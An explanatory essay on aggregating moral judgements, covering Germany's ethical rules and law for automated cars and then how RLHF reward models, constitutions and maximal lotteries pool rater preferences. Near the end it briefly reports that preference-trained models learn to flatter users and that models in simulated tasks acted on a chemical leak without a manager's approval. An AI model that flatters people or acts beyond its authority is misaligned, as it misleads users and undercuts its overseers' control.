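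The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. The seventh puts human life above animals and property. The ninth applies when a car cannot avoid hurting somebody, and forbids "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, and forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who have no part in them.

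The commission's reasons come from German constitutional law. After the attacks of September 2001, parliament allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The Constitutional Court struck down that power in 2006 because shooting down the plane would have meant using innocent passengers as mere instruments. The commission admits that this position is controversial among lawyers and philosophers, but thinks lawmakers should respect it.

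The commission also worried about outsiders making the decision, a concern that applies to any pooled rule. In its example, a car on a mountain road comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff. If software steers the car over, other people have decided that the driver should die, even if nearly everyone thinks that decision is right. In an interview for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a philosopher on the commission, said that programmers should not decide who lives and who dies. No rule can fully avoid such decisions, because a car programmed to brake in its lane will still hit whoever is standing there.

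In 2021 parliament wrote part of the ninth rule into the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The clause contains no rule about the number of people in danger.

In 2020, a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed judging driverless cars by how they spread risk over all their driving, so that pedestrians and cyclists, for example, get the same protection as other road users. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. Its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had helped to run both the Moral Machine and the earlier surveys on buying driverless cars. The recommendation is not law, but it applies to every journey, whereas the German clause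 applies only in the rare cases where someone's life is at stake whatever the car does.

#### What is left for a vote to decide

The German rule forbids choosing between people based on their personal features. A car may hit an old man instead of a child because it stayed in its lane, but not because he is old. A designer could therefore comply by leaving personal features out of the software's description of a crash. Of the 23 numbers in Noothigattu and colleagues' prototype, 20 are counts of characters by type. Merging all the human types into a single count would remove age, sex, fitness and status, and no majority of contributors could make the software consider them. Contributors could still vote on other matters, such as whether crossing illegally should count against someone, because that is an action and not a personal feature.

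Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a car must hit one of two people, and at its speed the collision would kill a healthy adult 30% of the time and a frail one 70% of the time. A car programmed to minimize deaths would hit the healthy adult. The commission says that programming cars to reduce injuries in general may be justifiable. But this car would be choosing by physical constitution, which the commission prohibits, and obeying that prohibition would lead to more deaths on average.

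The commission was least certain about how the number of victims should count. It accepted that cars might be programmed to keep that number low if this reduces the risk to every road user equally, and it compared this to compulsory vaccination. Nobody knows in advance who will be harmed, so adopting the policy is in everybody's interest. This argument is about the rule as a policy, which is how Jaques would want it judged, and it rests on something like unanimous consent.

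Equal reductions in risk are hard to achieve, however. Imagine 100 crashes a year in which a car must hit either one person walking alone or two people walking together. Choosing at random kills 150 people on average, 50 of them walking alone. Always sparing the pair kills 100 people, all of them walking alone. If everyone walks alone equally often, everyone is safer under the second rule. But a widow who always walks alone faces twice the risk she would under random choice, and has a good reason to reject the rule.

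The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It considers an exception for cases where all of them are already in immediate danger, as when a skidding car is bound to hit one group or another. Its members could not agree on the exception and asked for more research. The German rules therefore limit what a car may consider about a person without settling whether it may choose to hit fewer people.

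#### Does the rule override the public?

Critics can object that 14 appointed experts should not have overruled millions of people, but whether the experts did so depends on the question people were asked. Moral Machine visitors usually spared the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment when that was an option. Most people appear to agree with the commission on gender, fitness and status.

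The clearest conflict with public opinion is the commission's refusal to trade one life for several. Saving more lives was a popular choice in all of these surveys, even when people could choose equal treatment. Parliament did not copy the refusal into the 2021 clause, so on this point the law conflicts less with public opinion than the commission did.

The clause also has a democratic basis that a commission's report lacks, because elected representatives passed it and a later parliament could repeal it. But Germany's constitution protects human dignity, and no amendment can remove that protection. If judging lives by age violates dignity, as the commission's reasoning suggests, no majority could make it lawful for a car to do so. Otherwise, Germans who want cars to spare children first could still try to persuade parliament.

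## Language models trained on pooled human feedback

People also ask chatbots moral questions. A woman might ask whether to tell her dying grandmother that the woman's brother is in prison. No statute settles the matter, so the reply depends on how a company trained the chatbot, which usually includes paying raters to compare answers. The crash rule built from the Moral Machine was only a prototype, but companies already sell chatbots trained on pooled judgements.

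### From a rater's click to a chatbot's reply

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes in three stages.

1. Raters see a question with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. Software uses their picks to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

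The second stage usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians. If *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the scores of two answers, a randomly chosen rater prefers *y* to *z* with probability

$$P(y\text{ over }z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked by a rater. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The software searches for the scores that make the raters' actual picks most probable. Freedman and colleagues used the same formula for kidney patients, except that their scores were the exponentials of the scores used here.

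The raters never saw the woman's question and know nothing about her family. The reward model has to extend their judgements to answers they never read, to questions nobody asked them, and to everyone who uses the product. She cannot find out who the raters were or why they chose as they did. The formula also treats disagreement between raters as random error around one correct score, although on a question like hers they may disagree because their values differ.

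### Training as a Borda count

Suppose the raters did compare three answers to her question. Answer A is to lie to the grandmother, B is to tell her the truth only if she asks, and C is to tell her at once. Sixty percent of the raters want to spare the grandmother and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% think lying is wrong and rank them B, C, A.

| Share of raters who prefer | to A | to B | to C | Average |
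|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lie) | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (truth if asked) | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C (truth at once) | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Answer B has the highest average, so it wins a Borda count, although 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model also gives B the highest score. In general, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores if the software can assign any score to each answer and has data on what share of raters prefers each answer to each other one. According to the survey, the closest earlier statement of this result is in a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to language models in *Distributional Preference Learning* and studied its implications when raters differ in ways the software cannot detect.

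At the best fit, the total number of wins the scores predict for each answer against all its rivals must equal its actual total. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted total, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. The formula gets this comparison wrong because B's unanimous victory over C raises B's score.

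Many people would call B a good result, because every rater ranks it first or second and it avoids the lie that 40% of them reject. Borda counts tend to favour such compromises, and critics complain that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. But if more than two-thirds of raters had belonged to the first group, A would have won, and the chatbot would have recommended the lie even if the rest regarded lying as prohibited.

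Dropping C, which nobody ranks first, would also make A the winner, by 60% to 40%. Some companies replace the split on each pair with a single label for the answer the majority preferred. A would win under this method too, because a majority prefers it to each of its rivals. Whether the chatbot tells the woman to lie can therefore depend on which answers the company tests or how it simplifies the data.

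The third stage can then turn a small lead into near-certainty. In the idealised version of the training, the chance of giving answer *y* becomes proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where the first factor is its chance before this training and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If A and B were equally likely at first and β is 10, B becomes about 21 times as likely as A. Raters who disagreed by 60 to 40 have produced a chatbot that gives one piece of advice 95% of the time, and it is not the one that most of them preferred.

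### Several versions of the same answer

Companies usually have a language model write the answers that raters compare, and the model tends to word one idea in several ways. Suppose it produces four phrasings of answer B, "tell her if she asks", and one each of the other two answers. Raters split evenly between any two of these phrasings, so each version of B now averages (40 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 100)/5, or 58%. Answer A still averages 60%, so it now wins even though no rater's preferences have changed.

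Extra phrasings of C would have the opposite effect, because B beats them all. The reward model's ranking therefore depends partly on how often the language model happened to repeat itself. Deleting exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

The survey describes work by Procaccia and colleagues, who proved that standard training has this weakness and proposed a remedy. They place similar answers close together in a space and give less weight to answers in crowded regions, so that four phrasings of B count for roughly as much as one. Adding another paraphrase then hardly changes any score. But somebody has to decide which answers are similar. "You may lie to her" and "you may not lie to her" differ by one word, and a measure that treated them as the same answer would erase the moral disagreement between them.

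### When every rater prefers the losing answer

In these examples, each answer has its own score. But raters cannot compare everything a chatbot might write, so a real reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same settings for every answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a model can violate the unanimity condition even when it has every rater's complete ranking.

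The construction uses six answers and two features: firmness, meaning how plainly an answer tells the user what to do, and care, meaning how much attention it pays to other people. Two-thirds of the raters give an answer 1 point per unit of firmness and 2 per unit of care. The remaining third subtract 1 point per unit of firmness and ignore care. Three of the answers are far apart on these features, and each has a near copy among the other three.

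| Answer | Firmness | Care | Value to two-thirds of raters | Value to the other third | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.94 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −1.9 | 0.90 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.50 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Every rater prefers c′ to c. The majority like its extra care more than they miss the firmness, and the minority are glad that it is less firm. Yet the reward model scores c higher. (The published proof gave the majority equal weights on the two features, which would make them prefer c. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that it contains an incorrect value and that correcting it restores the result.)

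The reward model has only two adjustable weights, and the best fit sets them at about 0.39 for firmness and 0.15 for care. These values depend mainly on the 12 comparisons between very different answers. Answers c and c′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly hardly worsens the fit, while changing the weights enough to rank them correctly would make the predictions for the other pairs much worse.

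The failure comes from fitting one simple model to all the raters' comparisons at once. If each answer had its own score, the software could raise the score of c′ without changing the others. A Borda count would also rank c′ above c. Every rater prefers c′ to c, so anyone who prefers c to a third answer must also prefer c′ to it. This means c′ does at least as well as c against every other answer, and it beats c directly. Averaging the raters' own weights, as the crash prototype did, would also put c′ ahead.

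#### Would a bigger model help?

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the total difference in score that the software can assign. When raters disagree, training penalizes large differences in score because they make some raters' picks look very improbable. Most of the available difference therefore goes to the kinds of comparison that are frequent or involve very different answers. A unanimous preference can lose if it concerns a rare or subtle difference.

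Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Their proof covers scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. The set of answers that causes the failure grows with the model, from 8 answers in their construction for a polynomial of degree two to 112 for one of degree ten. A larger model may therefore correct a particular mistake without ruling out others. They conjecture that the result also holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

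Changing the data is another possible solution. A simple reward model has been proved to always respect unanimity in an idealised case where comparisons cover every possible kind of difference equally and all the differences are the same size. A company could move closer to this case by giving more weight to the kinds of comparison that are rare in its data, or by collecting more of them.

Ge and colleagues designed a different aggregation rule that always respects unanimity. It ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in majority votes, as far as the features and the raters' unanimous preferences allow. The researchers assume that, for each rater, some set of weights on those features can reproduce that rater's ranking. This assumption would fail for people who care about something the features leave out.

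#### Has it happened?

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The best evidence from real people comes from Nasipuri and colleagues, who used data from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a simple Bradley-Terry reward model to samples of 500 questions. The reward model reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71% of those on which only a majority did. A method they designed to avoid such reversals cut these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%.

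The failure therefore occurs outside specially constructed examples, at least in a reward model this simple. But the researchers built that model for an experiment, and these studies did not test one used in a commercial chatbot. Five people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 16, so some of the reversed preferences may have meant little. Thousands of raters are also unlikely to agree unanimously on any contested question. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a company pools a handful of principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model could then prefer an answer that is worse on all three.

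### What a comparison leaves out

A rater's click records which answer they prefer but not how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with students who ask a chatbot about paying for college. A minority from low-income families would benefit greatly from hearing about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students in financial need. The others would rather read about something else.

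Suppose 10% of students value information about grants at 20 points, while the other 90% lose 1 point by having to read past it. Mentioning the grants gains 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points per student on average. But 90% of comparisons go against the answer that mentions them, so it gets a low score. With more answers to compare, a Borda count partly reflects how strongly people prefer an answer, because someone who values it highly ranks it above many others. Once they rank it above nearly all the others, valuing it even more adds little or nothing to its score.

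#### Asking more

Asking each rater a second question can help show how strong their preferences are. If raters split 50:50 between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly favour each answer. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these situations. If each person answers the same question twice, about half of the indifferent raters will change their answer, while those with strong views will rarely do so.

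The survey reports proofs that, under certain assumptions about raters' preferences, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of people in the group and how common each type is. Designers can then pursue aims that one comparison per rater does not support, such as preferring an answer worth 2 points to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers also reveals more than a single comparison, and the time they take to choose can too.

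These methods assume that everything has some finite value to people, so a company would still have to ask about prohibitions separately.

### Choosing at random when answers form a cycle

Even with a perfect set of questions, majority preferences may run in a circle. If two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, no scores can fit. The Bradley-Terry formula would need each answer to score about 0.69 higher than the next, but the differences must add up to zero because the circle ends back at A. The best fit gives all three the same score.

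Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found that a more detailed reward model can make this worse. A crude model may be unable to distinguish A from C, so the cycle does not appear, but the differences that made people prefer one to the other are lost. A more detailed model keeps those differences but also captures more disagreements that no single score can represent. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

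A *maximal lottery* uses no scores. It assigns each answer a probability, chosen so that no other answer or lottery would beat it on average in a majority comparison. Suppose a hospital asks a language model which of three patients should get the last ventilator. Raters prefer A to B by 55% to 45%, B to C by 60% to 40% and C to A by 65% to 35%. The maximal lottery picks A one-third of the time, B half the time and C one-sixth of the time. Compared with always choosing any one of the patients, on average as many raters prefer the lottery's pick as prefer the alternative.

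Another argument for maximal lotteries is efficiency. Raters choose less predictably between two answers when they care little about the difference, so the proportions of their choices give some information about how strong their preferences are. In theory, a method can use this information to limit the average benefit it loses by having only comparisons. This loss can be measured as the ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit achieved. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, when raters are very consistent, the worst-case ratio for standard training is at least about twice that for a maximal lottery. A related method, Nash learning from human feedback, applies the idea behind maximal lotteries to whole language models, training them to produce answers that raters would prefer to those of any rival model.

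If a moral decision is randomised, two patients in exactly the same position may be treated differently. The hospital could tell a family that the draw was fair, but not why their father lost it. Some people would accept that when the majority preferences form a cycle, since any fixed choice would favour one patient over another whom most raters preferred. Others would think that a doctor who has reasons should act on them. The draw also has to be final. If the chatbot draws again each time, the woman can repeat her question until it tells her to lie, and her sister may get the opposite advice the same evening.

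A maximal lottery also gives minorities no protection when there is no cycle. In the grandmother example, a majority prefers A, the lie, to each of the other answers, so the lottery always selects it, as it would if A had only 51% support. The Borda count selects the compromise in the same example.

### Pooling principles instead of answers

A company can also ask people what principles a model should follow. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles called a constitution, and these comparisons replace many of those made by people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

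Participants proposed statements on an online platform and voted on other people's, casting an average of 34 votes each. The platform identified two groups with different opinions. The organisers favoured statements that both groups supported and left out divisive ones, such as those that put the common good ahead of individual liberty or the reverse. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained a model on the public constitution, and in tests it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's version and did about as well on language and mathematics.

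Participants had far more influence over the wording than raters usually do, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. But Anthropic and its partner chose whom to invite, supplied the first statements, removed some proposals, merged similar ones and turned the results into instructions for training. Participants also voted on separate statements, not on the finished constitution. Requiring support from both groups makes it less likely that the combined principles will be ones nobody accepts but, as with the crash rule, does not rule it out.

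Leaving out divisive statements also leaves the hardest questions unanswered. A constitution that calls for both honesty and kindness does not settle what the model should do about the grandmother. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. Here the model uses that discretion, and how it does so depends on the rest of its training.

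OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In 2025 it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then comparing their rankings with what the document implied. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they did not, the company drew up possible changes and adopted some. OpenAI chose the questions and the possible answers, and decided which changes to make.

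In both projects the company took advice from the public but made the final decision itself, much as the Moral Machine team recommends for governments. Participants could not veto the result. But government officials who reject public advice answer to voters and courts, whereas a company answers mainly to its customers, investors and regulators.

### How models choose between kidney patients

Few raters compare answers about who should get a kidney, so a model that answers such a question is extending what it learned elsewhere. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of several language models from 2024 and 2025 with those of people in earlier studies, including the 289 workers whom Freedman and colleagues surveyed.

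The models made the same choices as people when nearly everyone agreed, but differed from them when people were divided. The 289 workers generally gave more weight to a patient's age than to drinking, while many of the models did the opposite. Some models always followed a single feature. Two versions of DeepSeek, for example, always chose the younger patient, however ill that patient was or however heavily they drank. People would sometimes choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. In the controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, most models often chose the patient whom most people had not chosen.

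The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In one set of 14 pairs, people went against the majority 17.3% of the time. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, its answers departed from its usual choice between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. Offering a coin flip as a third option made little difference to the models because they rarely chose it, while people chose it regularly across the pairs. A hospital that consulted such a model would get a confident answer to a question on which the public disagrees.

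Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten choices from each. The most accurate model's score rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When people could also choose to flip a coin, training taught the models to do so, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a firm choice, and they didn't flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

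The study does not establish why the models differ from people. The cause could be the raters, the company's principles or the text the models first learned language from. Whatever the cause, a model trained on pooled feedback may not reflect the public's pooled view on a subject the raters never discussed.

Matching the public's overall answers would not be enough either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% choose option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but it matches the overall 50:50 split exactly.

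A model may not even apply one rule consistently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine leading models in charge of simulated tasks, such as deciding whether to intervene in a chemical leak without a manager's approval. They reworded each situation five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Contributors could hardly have accepted a policy that depends on wording none of them would think matters.

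### A floor that preferences cannot override

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should stop treating pooled preferences as the goal. Raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, sound confident or flatter them, even though most people say they want accuracy and honesty, so a model trained on their choices learns to please them. Adding more raters would not correct this, since they share the tendency, and neither would a fairer aggregation rule, since it would still combine the same ratings.

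Kazeev and Phan propose that a model should aim at competence, or solving the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. The model may not break these limits to win approval or even to achieve a better outcome, so it may not exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to persuade a patient to take it. If it cannot help without crossing a limit, it can always refuse. People's differing values would still shape its tone and its choices among the options the limits allow.

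These limits, like Germany's rule for driverless cars, apply before any preferences are weighed. They would prevent some of the worst results of pooling, because the model would not state a falsehood however many raters preferred it.

But somebody has to choose the limits, and Kazeev and Phan defend theirs partly on the grounds that people want them on reflection, which is still a claim about preferences. They also accept compromises. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. They would let practical pressures affect how strictly a company enforces the standard, as long as it stays above what is normal in the surrounding society.

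The floor also leaves most moral questions open. It forbids the chatbot from lying to the woman, but advising her to lie to her grandmother is a different act, and the proposal permits some help with persuasion that is not fully candid. If all three answers are allowed, the company still needs a way to choose between them. It could pool raters' preferences again, with the difficulties described above, or have the chatbot set out the considerations on each side and let the woman decide, since she knows her grandmother.
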